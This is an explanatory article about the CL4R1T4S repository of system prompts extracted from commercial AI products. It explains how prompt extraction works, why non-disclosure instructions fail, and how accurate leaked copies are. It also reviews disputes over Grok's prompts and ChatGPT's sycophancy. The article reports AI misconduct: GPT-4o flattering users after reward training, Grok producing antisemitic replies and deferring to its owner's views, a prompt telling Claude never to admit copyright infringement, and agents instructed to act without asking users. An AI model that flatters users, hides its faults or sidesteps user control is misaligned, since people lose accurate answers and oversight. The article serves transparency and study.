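# CL4R1T4S: the public collection of system prompts extracted from AI products

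## What is CL4R1T4S?

CL4R1T4S is a public GitHub repository that collects the hidden instructions of commercial AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the coding tool Cursor. The pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator opened it in March 2025. The name is *claritas*, Latin for "clarity", with digits replacing some letters. Pliny and other contributors extracted most of the texts from the running products, usually from the model's own replies.

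### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message to set how the model behaves in a product. Users normally never see it. Suppose a garden shop puts a chatbot on its website. The system prompt might read:

> You are Fern, the assistant of Hollis Garden Supplies. Answer questions about plants, tools and orders. Keep replies under 100 words. Do not recommend other shops. If a customer wants a refund, give the address of the returns page.

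A customer then types, "Where can I get cheaper compost?" The model receives the shop's text followed by the customer's question as one input, and replies with the cheapest compost that Hollis sells. The customer can't see from the screen why the reply left out the supermarket down the road.

If the customer insists on hearing about the supermarket, the two instructions conflict, and the shop's should take priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and what users think of them, describes the intended order. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and last whatever the model's tools return, such as the text of a web page. The company that built the model also has rules that the shop cannot lift. Developers train models to follow this order, but models can still fail to do so.

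Training adjusts a model's internal parameters, takes a great deal of computing, and affects every product that uses the model. A system prompt doesn't change those parameters. The developer can rewrite it in a text editor, and the new behaviour starts with the next conversation. Neumann and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's prompts for Claude, which changed within months from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions of it. A system prompt therefore shows the part of a product's behaviour that its developer can change fastest, but none of the behaviour that comes from training, so a model may refuse a request that its prompt doesn't mention.

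The full prompt usually also includes tool definitions, which describe the functions a model can call, such as web search, and how to use them. Fern's prompt might define a function for looking up orders, giving its name, what it does, and that it needs an order number. The model writes a call in the required format, and the shop's software runs it and adds the result to the model's input.

In the largest products, tool definitions and skill manuals now take up far more of the prompt than instructions about behaviour. In November 2026, a little over two hours after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Pliny posted to GitHub what was presented as the model's full prompt. It ran to 953,659 characters, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that did not name the repository. About 196,000 characters covered behaviour, memory and safety, about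 330,000 defined 128 tools, and 428,000 made up 44 "skill" manuals, which give step-by-step instructions for jobs such as producing a slide deck or booking a table by phone. The prompt that leaked for Fable 5 five months earlier had about 120,000 characters in total. People use "system prompt" for both the behavioural text and the whole package, so a comparison of lengths means little unless it specifies which was measured.

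### Why a model can reveal its prompt

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions it received. This is possible because a language model generates its reply from everything in its input, including the system prompt, and can repeat a sentence from that prompt much as it can repeat one from the user. The order of priority among instructions does not prevent this, because it determines which instruction the model should follow, and the model can still read all of the text. Extraction does not require breaking into a server, since the text appears in the chat window as an ordinary answer.

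Many developers therefore add a non-disclosure instruction, which tells the model not to reveal its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers do so. The instruction is part of the same input, however, and works only as long as the model obeys it. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from four public collections and often found such instructions. Since most of those prompts were leaked, they advise against treating non-disclosure instructions as an effective barrier.

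An extracted prompt is text that someone obtains from the running product in this way. A published prompt is one that the company itself has released, in whole or in part. For instance, Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its Claude apps on its *System Prompts* page. The difference matters for everything in CL4R1T4S because a model can garble or invent text when it appears to be quoting its prompt.

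### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny uses the account name elder-plinius on GitHub and @elder_plinius on X, and is best known for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode dated 16 December, describes itself as the first major podcast for Pliny and a colleague, John V. The producers disguised both voices. Their notes say that Pliny created "universal" jailbreaks and turned down a challenge from Anthropic. They also describe the guests as leaders of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who probe AI systems for weaknesses and favour openness about what they find.

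Before CL4R1T4S, Pliny had already published the extracted system prompt of Google's Gemini in a GitHub repository. CL4R1T4S extended the idea from one company's product to "virtually all major AI models + agents", according to its README.

### How the repository works

Pliny created the repository on 4 March 2025, according to the *CL4R1T4S* entry in ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The repository uses AGPL-3.0, a free-software licence that lets anyone copy and alter the contents provided they pass on the same terms. This licence is an odd fit for texts that other companies wrote. *A prompt archive with live prompt-injection risk*, a short guide to the repository from ghtrends, cautions that both permission and authenticity vary from file to file.

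The repository contained little at first. Its README, the page shown to visitors, had only a title and the line "SYSTEM TRANSPARENCY FOR ALL". On 20 April 2025, all but one entry in the file list had last changed between 16 and 20 April, which suggests that the collection was assembled in the middle of that month rather than when the repository opened.

The files are plain text and, according to the software directory SourceForge, sorted into folders by company or product. File names often include a date. For example, elder-plinius's *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* has 254 lines and begins by stating the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, and the current date, which matches the one in the file name. When the dates match like this, the text itself provides some evidence of when somebody captured it.

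Anyone can contribute to *CL4R1T4S* by sending a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner accepts or declines, or by contacting Pliny on X or Discord. elder-plinius asks contributors for the model's name and version, the date of extraction "if known", and notes on context, which are "optional but helpful". The invitation covers anything that people "leak, extract, or reverse-engineer". An extracted prompt is at least text that some model produced, while a reverse-engineered one may be a reconstruction from behaviour. Under these rules, a file can enter the collection with no record of how or when its contributor got it.

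### The argument in the README

Pliny justifies the collection by arguing that AI companies shape their models' behaviour with very long prompts that users do not see. According to Pliny, these prompts determine what a model cannot say, what persona it must adopt, how it should "lie, refuse, or redirect", and which ethical or political assumptions it brings along. Pliny adds that a growing number of people rely on AI as a trusted source, so the hidden instructions influence how the public thinks and behaves. Pliny therefore concludes that people need to see them, as the motto says: "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input."

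Pliny wrote the argument in stages. The first full README had neither the motto nor the sentence on people's growing reliance on AI. It went straight from hidden prompts to the claim that anyone who uses an AI without knowing its system prompt is talking to a "shadow-puppet". The motto was in place by 12:54 (US Eastern time) on 20 April 2025, in a version that still said "know the input". Pliny added the sentence on reliance about an hour later, and had changed "know" to "understand" by 24 April.

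Later edits made the claims more modest. In the April text, hidden instructions "also affect" the public; in the version elder_plinius had up by June 2025, they "can affect" it. The April text also described the user of an AI with an unknown prompt as "not talking to intelligence", which became not talking to "a neutral intelligence". The second change is a real improvement, because whether a user has read the prompt has nothing to do with whether the model is intelligent, but might have something to do with whether it is neutral if the prompt contains a slant.

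The motto still overstates the importance of system prompts. Training also shapes a model's answers, so even the complete prompt only partly explains any given reply. Reading the prompt can reveal some reasons for distrust, such as a line that favours the company's own products, but it can't by itself establish that the output deserves trust.

The README also contains text addressed to AI models. ghtrends compares this text to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

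### Growth and similar collections

GitHub users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show approval, so stars are a rough gauge of attention. On 24 April 2025, seven weeks after it opened, CL4R1T4S had 1,346 stars and 405 forks, which are copies made under other users' accounts. Neumann and colleagues recorded about 7,300 stars on 2 July 2025. The newsletter Changelog Nightly listed 19,260 on 20 April 2026, in *hermes-agent, CL4R1T4S, browser-harness, hyperframes, awesome-design-md and more!* (2026), and 33,521 on 13 June, in *CL4R1T4S, container and more!*. The repository therefore gained roughly 40 stars a day between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than 260 a day over the next eight weeks. Its one-line description opened with "SYSTEM PROMPT TRANSPARENCY FOR ALL" in April 2025 and with "LEAKED SYSTEM PROMPTS" a year later.

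GitHub has three similar collections, which people usually refer to by their owners' account names: x1xhlol, jujumilk3 and asgeirtj. All three had more stars than CL4R1T4S in July 2025, though stars are not evidence that a file is accurate.

| Collection | Stars, 2 July 2025 | Prompts in Neumann and colleagues' sample | Mean length in that sample (characters) | Files in Patsakis and colleagues' corpus, mid-2026 |
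|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1xhlol | 65,900 | 30 | 19,345 | 112 |
| jujumilk3 | 11,500 | 41 | 4,782 | not in the corpus |
| asgeirtj | 7,500 | 8 | 7,769 | 231 |
| CL4R1T4S | 7,300 | 19 | 10,313 | 66 |

The 2025 sample sizes somewhat understate the size of CL4R1T4S. Neumann and colleagues started with the repositories that had the most stars and removed duplicates as they went, so a prompt that both x1xhlol and Pliny had collected would have been counted under x1xhlol. The 2026 figures from Patsakis and colleagues are a better guide to size, and CL4R1T4S is the smallest of the three collections they include.

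Unlike Pliny's collection, asgeirtj's, owned by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, also archives the prompts that Anthropic has published, in a series that runs from July 2024 to May 2026. Patsakis and colleagues tagged 31 files in their corpus as official, all of them from that archive. These files gave them text of known origin and date, which CL4R1T4S alone could not have provided, to compare with the extracted prompts. The full title of x1xhlol's collection, owned by Lucas Valbuena, includes "models of AI tools" as well as system prompts. In 2025 its texts were the longest on average, and those in jujumilk3's collection were the shortest.

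CL4R1T4S stands out more for its owner, Pliny, than for the prompts it contains. Pliny collects prompts but also extracts them, sometimes within hours of a model's release, and publishes them as part of an open campaign against secrecy.

Patsakis and colleagues found less overlap between such repositories than one might expect, with 341 of their 407 files having no near-duplicate in another collection. Their matching rule probably accounts for some of this, since it would miss two captures of the same product if the wording differed enough. Still, for most of the files, a reader who doubts the text has no closely matching copy in another collection to check it against.

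## How accurate are the extracted prompts, and what do they contain?

The best evidence on accuracy concerns Claude, because Anthropic publishes part of each prompt, which researchers can compare with the extracted copy. In four of five such comparisons, most of the published text appeared word for word in the extracted copy. The unpublished text, which makes up most of every extracted prompt in those comparisons, can't be checked this way.

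### How an extracted prompt can mislead

A model may invent part of an extracted prompt, and it can also be wrong about what its input contains. 凤凰网 reports that shortly after the Fable 5.2 leak, Pliny hid a sentence about liking turtles in a tag that Claude's web version attaches to each user message. Claude replied twice that it had received a blank message. Pliny then asked it to guess an animal that Pliny liked, and it answered "turtle". A model's claim that it has recited its whole prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has.

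Copies can also leave things out. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 88 prompts from six public collections, describes two copies of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, one with 102,000 characters and the other with 237,000. The longer one included the full tool definitions. Both could be accurate, but anyone who searched the shorter copy for a rule about a tool might wrongly conclude that there was none.

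A product may not have a single system prompt to extract. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, although the model could still describe detailed rules for using it. According to Fable 5.1, its prompt had a core text followed by blocks that vary with the features turned on in that session, and the rules came from one of those blocks. This is only the model's own account, but if it is right, two people could extract different texts on the same day and both have accurate copies.

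Prompts also go out of date. Anthropic lists three versions of the Claude Opus 4 prompt dated from 22 May to 5 August 2025. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) found that the new prompt had dropped a passage telling Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it. Anyone still relying on the June file for Fable 5 in September would have thought that rule was still in Claude's prompt. Since elder-plinius asks contributors for an extraction date only if they know it, a reader of CL4R1T4S can't always tell how old a file is.

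### Agreement between separate extractions

Extracting a prompt several times in separate chats can expose invented text, because made-up passages should vary between chats while text that is really in the input should stay the same. Maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they do this, and that they also check that each text is consistent and plausible for its product. The paper does not name these maintainers, so it is unclear whether Pliny was one of them.

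Lin and colleagues also compared copies of the same product's prompt across collections, using this measure:

> overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of one copy + length of the other)

Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another collection. For 22 of those 50, the closest counterpart overlapped by more than 70%. The overlap was above 90% for 12 of the 22, including 8 that were practically identical.

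A low score is weak evidence of a fake, because differences in length lower the score. Even if the longer copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt contained the entire shorter copy word for word, the overlap would be only 2 × 102 ÷ (102 + 237), or 60%.

High scores are ambiguous too. Two files may be nearly identical because separate extractions agree, which is good evidence of accuracy, or because somebody copied one extraction into a second collection, which adds no evidence. Lin and colleagues call the collections independently maintained, but separate maintainers can still copy from the same source. Most files in the larger corpus that Patsakis and colleagues assembled have no near-duplicate in another collection, so this ambiguity doesn't affect them.

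### Comparison with published prompts

Patsakis and colleagues had a stronger check for a handful of files because, for five Claude models, their corpus held both an extracted prompt and the one that Anthropic had published. They collected prompts from 62 vendors between 17 June and 11 July 2026. Their counts for the four source collections add up to 439, but the final corpus has 407, which may be because they excluded material such as bare tool schemas.

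They compared each pair by containment, the share of the published prompt's five-word sequences that appear word for word in the extracted one:

> containment = published five-word sequences also found in the extracted prompt ÷ all five-word sequences in the published prompt

The garden shop's prompt includes the line "Answer questions about plants, tools and orders." Its seven words make three five-word sequences. If an extracted copy had "deliveries" instead of "orders", two of the three would still match, so containment would be 67%. In the middle of a longer text, one wrong word breaks five sequences, so small errors lower the score quickly.

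The published prompt for Fable 5 has 2,677 words, which make 2,673 five-word sequences if none repeats. The extracted prompt has 17,501 words. It contains about 2,350 of the published sequences (88% containment) and lacks about 320. About 64 scattered one-word changes could account for the missing sequences, and so could the omission of a single passage of a little over 300 words. Even a perfect copy might score slightly under 100%, because a published prompt can contain placeholders that the running product fills in. The prompt for Fable 5.1, for example, has one for the current date and time.

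| Model | Containment | Extracted words | Published words | Extracted ÷ published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 24,784 | 3,344 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 17,501 | 2,677 | 6.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 14,190 | 2,819 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 21,177 | 3,678 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 23,425 | 2,882 | 8.1 |

Sonnet 4.6 is the outlier, which Patsakis and colleagues note but don't explain. Excluding it raises average containment from 76% to 86%. Anthropic lists only one published version of the prompt for that model, so they are unlikely to have compared the extracted file with the wrong version. The file may come from a different Claude product, the model may have paraphrased its prompt, or the extraction may be bad.

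The other four scores are good evidence that people can extract system prompts and that these files are not entirely invented. They are much weaker evidence about the text Anthropic has not published. In the Fable 5 file, the matching sequences make up only about 13% of the extracted text, which leaves roughly 15,000 words with nothing to compare them to. A forger could add 15,000 words of fiction to Anthropic's published prompt and score 100%. There is no sign that anyone did this, but containment would not detect it. It would also miss the errors in an honest extraction if the model recited the behavioural rules correctly but garbled the tool definitions.

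Testing the product's behaviour can sometimes help verify the unpublished part of an extracted prompt. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison typed in the request and got a reply almost identical to the sample, including the skateboarding axolotl that Claude offers in place of Sonic. If an unpublished passage contained an equally odd example, a similar result would be fairly convincing evidence that the passage is real, but most tool definitions contain nothing distinctive enough to test this way.

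Comparing successive extracted files is riskier than reading one, because a passage that first appears in a newer CL4R1T4S file may not be new to the product. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 15,049 words added or removed between consecutive Claude prompts in CL4R1T4S. For the prompts Anthropic publishes, the average was 1,319 in the Sonnet series and 1,424 in the Opus series, less than a tenth as many. Length probably accounts for much of the gap, because the extracted prompts in the table are on average 6.6 times as long as the published ones. The rest could come from real changes to Claude's tools, or from extractions that captured more of the prompt for one model than for the next. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the extracted series as evidence of an unstable record.

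### How much of Claude's prompt is unpublished?

News reports on the leaks tend to lead with their size. 新智元's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reported that the Fable 5.1 file in CL4R1T4S had more than 275,000 characters, compared with about 27,000 in the published prompt, and quoted Pliny as saying that Anthropic had released only 10%. For Fable 5.2, 凤凰网 reported that the extracted file had nearly 954,000 characters, about 30 times the 31,881 published.

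Most of that difference comes from tool definitions and skill manuals. Anthropic's published text is a core prompt, so it is fairer to compare it with the roughly 196,000 characters on behaviour, memory and safety. That reduces the difference to about sixfold.

Even the sixfold figure is valid only if both texts belong to the same product, and they probably don't. According to 凤凰网, Pliny got the prompt out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's published prompts cover the Claude website and phone apps, and Willison regrets that they leave out Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product. But the extracted file includes instructions for booking a restaurant by phone and renewing a prescription, which would be odd in a coding tool, so it may combine material from several products, or the report may be wrong about the source. Until the source is clear, neither 30 nor six measures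 how much Anthropic withholds about its chat app.

Anthropic does withhold part of the system prompt, if the extractions are accurate. The copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig used, from asgeirtj's collection, has detailed rules on what Claude may store in its long-term memory. For instance, Claude may store the amount of a person's monthly rent but not their salary. Rules like these affect users directly, and according to Fable 5.1's own output, its notes on memory are among the blocks that Anthropic leaves out of the published core.

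### What the prompts contain

Most of the text in leaked prompts is closer to a technical manual than to a statement of a company's values, which is what people often read them for. Patsakis and colleagues split all 407 prompts into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted each block by function with a simple word-matching program. Instructions about tools and procedures accounted for 58% of the words, formatting and style for 12%, memory and context for 7%, and safety policy for 5%. In prompts for coding agents and other autonomous agents, tools and procedures accounted for more than 80%.

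These figures are rough. When Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks, the program had sorted 35 correctly, including four out of six for tools and four out of six for safety. The check was itself automated, and six blocks are too few to give a reliable error rate for either category. Still, a large error would not change the ranking. If a third of the words counted under tools were really about safety, tools would still have about 39% of the words and safety about 25%.

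Lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" show the same pattern. In a separate count, 639 of them concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. Developers seem to use emphasis mostly for instructions such as calling a function in the right format.

In the published Claude prompts, 34.5% of the words are about safety and 17.1% are about tools. In the matching extracted prompts, 8.9% are about safety and 57.2% are about tools. Because the extracted prompts are full-length, they still contain more text about safety, as well as far more about tools. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives about 1,100 words on safety in a published prompt and about 1,800 in an extracted one.

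The amount of text on a subject is also a poor guide to its importance, since one sentence can set a policy. 凤凰网 highlighted a passage in the Fable 5.2 file describing training that weakened the model's ability to optimise kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The passage also includes an instruction for Claude to be less confident on such tasks. According to the article, the stated reason is safety, but the real one is to stop others from using Claude to speed up their own AI training. If the extraction is accurate, it is evidence of the restriction and the stated reason, but the other motive is the article's inference.

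### The AISPA audit

Lin and colleagues asked whether individual instructions help or harm the user. They used AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), which covers eight dimensions: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user control, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. The auditors marked each relevant passage, usually a sentence, as protective or problematic on one or more dimensions. They left out instructions that a product needs to work, such as one to save preferences with a memory tool, but a clause forbidding the product to save sensitive data would count as protective.

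The audit had three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed as many candidate passages as it could find. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the resulting set and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed, so the count of problematic instructions is conservative, at least by the experts' own standards.

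Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had them on all eight dimensions. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. The most common kind involved user control, often in coding assistants and autonomous agents whose prompts told them to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. Some of these labels are debatable, because a person who has asked an agent to finish a job unattended may not want it to stop for permission at each step.

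Lin and colleagues also found that the average number of protective entries per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. But average prompt length rose from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3. Some of the growth in length may come from people capturing more of each prompt.

The paper gives two different totals. Its abstract describes a review of 3,249 instructions, while its results section has 2,420 entries from 1,818 distinct passages. An entry is one passage judged on one dimension, so a passage judged on two dimensions counts twice. Adding the 44 borderline entries that the experts set aside brings the total to only 2,464. The 3,249 figure may date from before the final screening, but Lin and colleagues don't explain it. The safer figure is 2,420, because the paper breaks it down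 into 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones.

The sample is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that leaked prompts may over-represent products that are easy to extract from or popular with technical users. Only nine of the 88 prompts came from CL4R1T4S, so the audit provides little evidence about that collection. The audit also counts successive versions of a chatbot as separate products, including six generations each of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The 38.6% is therefore a share of the prompts leaked over about two years, and the share among AI products in use today could be quite different.

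The audit is compatible with the finding that only 5% of the words in system prompts concern safety, because the two studies measure different things. Patsakis and colleagues counted words, most of which describe how to operate tools. Lin and colleagues set aside purely functional instructions and checked whether each product had at least one problematic instruction among the rest. Problematic entries were only 3% of their total, an average of about two for each of the 34 products that had any. A line telling a coding assistant to run commands without asking might take up a dozen words in a prompt of several thousand. The word-matching program would probably count it under tools, and the auditors could mark it as a failure of user control.

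## How were the prompts used in public disputes, and how did companies respond?

Pliny supplied the texts in two of the best-known episodes, the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and the discussion of Claude 4's unpublished tool definitions a month later. The disputes over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, relied mainly on text that other users extracted or that xAI released. Of the three companies involved, only xAI began publishing its chat prompts because of a scandal, and it has not kept the published versions up to date.

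### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, people on X asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation there and told it to share its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok replied that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

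xAI confirmed that the instruction was real. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. The instruction's existence is therefore well established, but only xAI's word supports its account of who added it and why.

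Babuschkin presented the discovery as a success for openness. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote in a post that has since disappeared from X. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also contained a non-disclosure instruction. Babuschkin said the line was there only to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its answers. That is plausible, since most users would not want to read the instructions before getting an answer. Still, xAI had not yet published its prompts, so the prompt was open only to users who went looking for it.

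Pliny's collection, CL4R1T4S, had no role because it opened nine days after Babuschkin's posts. As far as these reports show, Pliny had no role either. They credit users of X.

In April, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump in answer to the same question, and took the consistency of the new answers as a sign that Grok had been deliberately modified. This time there was no prompt text to support the suspicion. Either a new instruction or further training could have caused the change.

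### xAI's public prompts

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball pitcher's pay. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. The prompts appeared there within days, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The repository, grok-prompts, uses the same licence as CL4R1T4S.

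Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited the public prompt to say that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because anyone could read the prompt, the new line was an obvious possible cause. xAI deleted it on 9 July, as Neumann and colleagues document. The next day, the developer Simon Willison guessed that this line and another about media bias had caused the problem.

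On 12 July xAI blamed different lines. It had removed parts of the system to see what changed, and identified three instructions as the main causes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Willison noted that the line about giving offence did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which meant the public repository was incomplete.

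Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI traced the fault to outdated code, removed it and promised to publish the new prompt. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July episode to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May episode.

The later edits are consistent with xAI's account but don't prove it. On 12 July xAI restored a milder permission for Grok to be politically incorrect and kept its instruction to assume bias in the media, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Restoring those ideas would have been reckless if they had been the main cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that any prompt edit could fully explain the behavior, because a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right,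 the prompt mattered only because xAI's training had left Grok so easily influenced.

The repository was more useful a few days later. Users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for its maker's. On 15 July the company added a line requiring "independent analysis" and pointed the public to the edit on GitHub. Outsiders could see the complaint, the explanation and the exact change in wording.

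Between these two episodes, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, would not show its prompt and had confirmed that it had been told not to. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first treated this as a reversal of Babuschkin's position, then added two updates. The website may have failed to display a prompt that contained formatting tags. Another user did get Grok 4 Heavy to print a prompt, but it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. The original report came from one anonymous user, so it is poor evidence that xAI had changed its policy.

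xAI's own website exposed some of its prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that these included the instructions for several characters, one of which was instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

xAI's archive has since fallen behind. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to grok-prompts, although xAI had been announcing Grok 4.6 on one platform after another in August. Perhaps Grok's prompts really went ten months without an edit. But xAI changed them several times in a single week in July 2025, so it is more likely that the repository no longer matches the product.

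### ChatGPT's flattery and the "vibe" instruction

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised everything. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, which it called "absolutely pivotal". A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy.

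OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous model the next day. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the first fix on X and blamed a system message with unintended effects. His explanation drew attention to the prompt, which OpenAI hadn't published.

Willison asked whether anyone had saved the text from before and after the fix, and Pliny had both. Willison (2025) posted the differences on 29 April in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement dropped that line and instructed the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The change seemed to support OpenAI's explanation, which had blamed the prompt. Goldman reported both passages, crediting Pliny, but warned that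 the problem probably went deeper than a few words.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) attributed the new model's sycophancy to its training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI described its edit to the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the harm before the full rollback.

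The post does not mention the "vibe" line. Willison later wrote in a note added to the comparison that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The denial is therefore second-hand, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account of the training. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) also emphasizes that OpenAI had replaced the model itself as well as changing the prompt.

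Even if Pliny's two texts were accurate, the conclusion people drew from them could be wrong. A difference between two prompts doesn't establish why a product's behaviour changed, because the developer may have changed other things at the same time. To separate the causes, someone would have to test both the old and the new model with each prompt. If the new model flattered people with either prompt and the old one with neither, then the change in model caused the flattery. ChatGPT's users couldn't run that test because OpenAI chose both the model and the prompt.

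OpenAI said that its prompt edit removed much of the negative impact. The original prompt may still not have caused the flattery, because an instruction to stop flattering people can partly suppress a habit that came from training.

Dated copies of earlier prompts offer an easier check. If a copy from before the update already contained the "vibe" line, that line alone can't explain a change that began with the update, although it might have made the new model's flattery worse. An archive like CL4R1T4S is useful for this check as long as its dates are right.

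After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to test specifically for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promised changes did not include publishing ChatGPT's system prompt.

### Claude 4's missing tool definitions

The Claude 4 episode was more a request for better documentation than a scandal. Anthropic published the system prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) praised the company for this but was disappointed that it had left out the tool definitions. Pliny's GitHub repository had a full copy, which The Decoder put at more than 60,000 characters. The copy opened with the material Anthropic had published, and Willison used the rest as a manual.

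The instructions for web search alone took up 6,471 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Claude was supposed to use anywhere from no searches to more than five tool calls, depending on the question, and at least five if a user asked for a "deep dive". It could include only one short quotation from its search results in each answer, and no song lyrics. The instructions also included the line "Never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused", on the grounds that Claude is not a lawyer. That line was not in the published text, though anyone asking Claude whether it had copied something would have reason to want to know about it.

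Willison also found a mistake in the prompt. It gave a supposedly complete list of the software libraries available in Artifacts, a feature that lets Claude build small apps inside a chat, but Willison had seen at least one other, Pyodide, working there. A prompt records what the developer told the model, so even a perfect copy can be wrong about the product.

Willison ended by asking Anthropic to publish the tool definitions and other companies to follow its example. Eleven months later, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic still had not published the definitions. Willison asked Claude for them, and it listed 23 tools with their descriptions. So Anthropic does not seem to have been guarding the definitions closely, even though it left them off its page.

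Willison needed no leak for the rest of that comparison, because Anthropic had published both versions. A reader with only the two prompts could again have easily misread some of the edits as Anthropic changing its mind. In the 4.7 prompt, Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid describing actions between asterisks, presumably because the new model had stopped doing it. It also dropped a statement that Donald Trump was president, because the new model's training data was recent enough to include that fact.

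The prompt for Claude Opus 5 leaked on 24 July 2026, and Anthropic's published version has the same date. In August, Willison quoted a passage from the prompt about Anthropic's suspension of access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had suspended access in June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The passage tells Claude to confirm these events if asked, because they happened after its training data ends and it might otherwise deny them. It also tells Claude to describe the controls fairly without offering an opinion.

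### What the companies publish now

In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. His claim leaves out xAI's repository, though xAI had not updated it in the previous five months.

Anthropic is the least open of the three companies about its coding tools. Claude Code was closed source when Willison compared coding tools in December 2025, and he had intercepted its prompt that October to read it. The public code for OpenAI's Codex includes its instructions, including a rule that GPT-5.5 should not mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are relevant. The French company Mistral also released its coding agent, Vibe, with the prompts in readable files.

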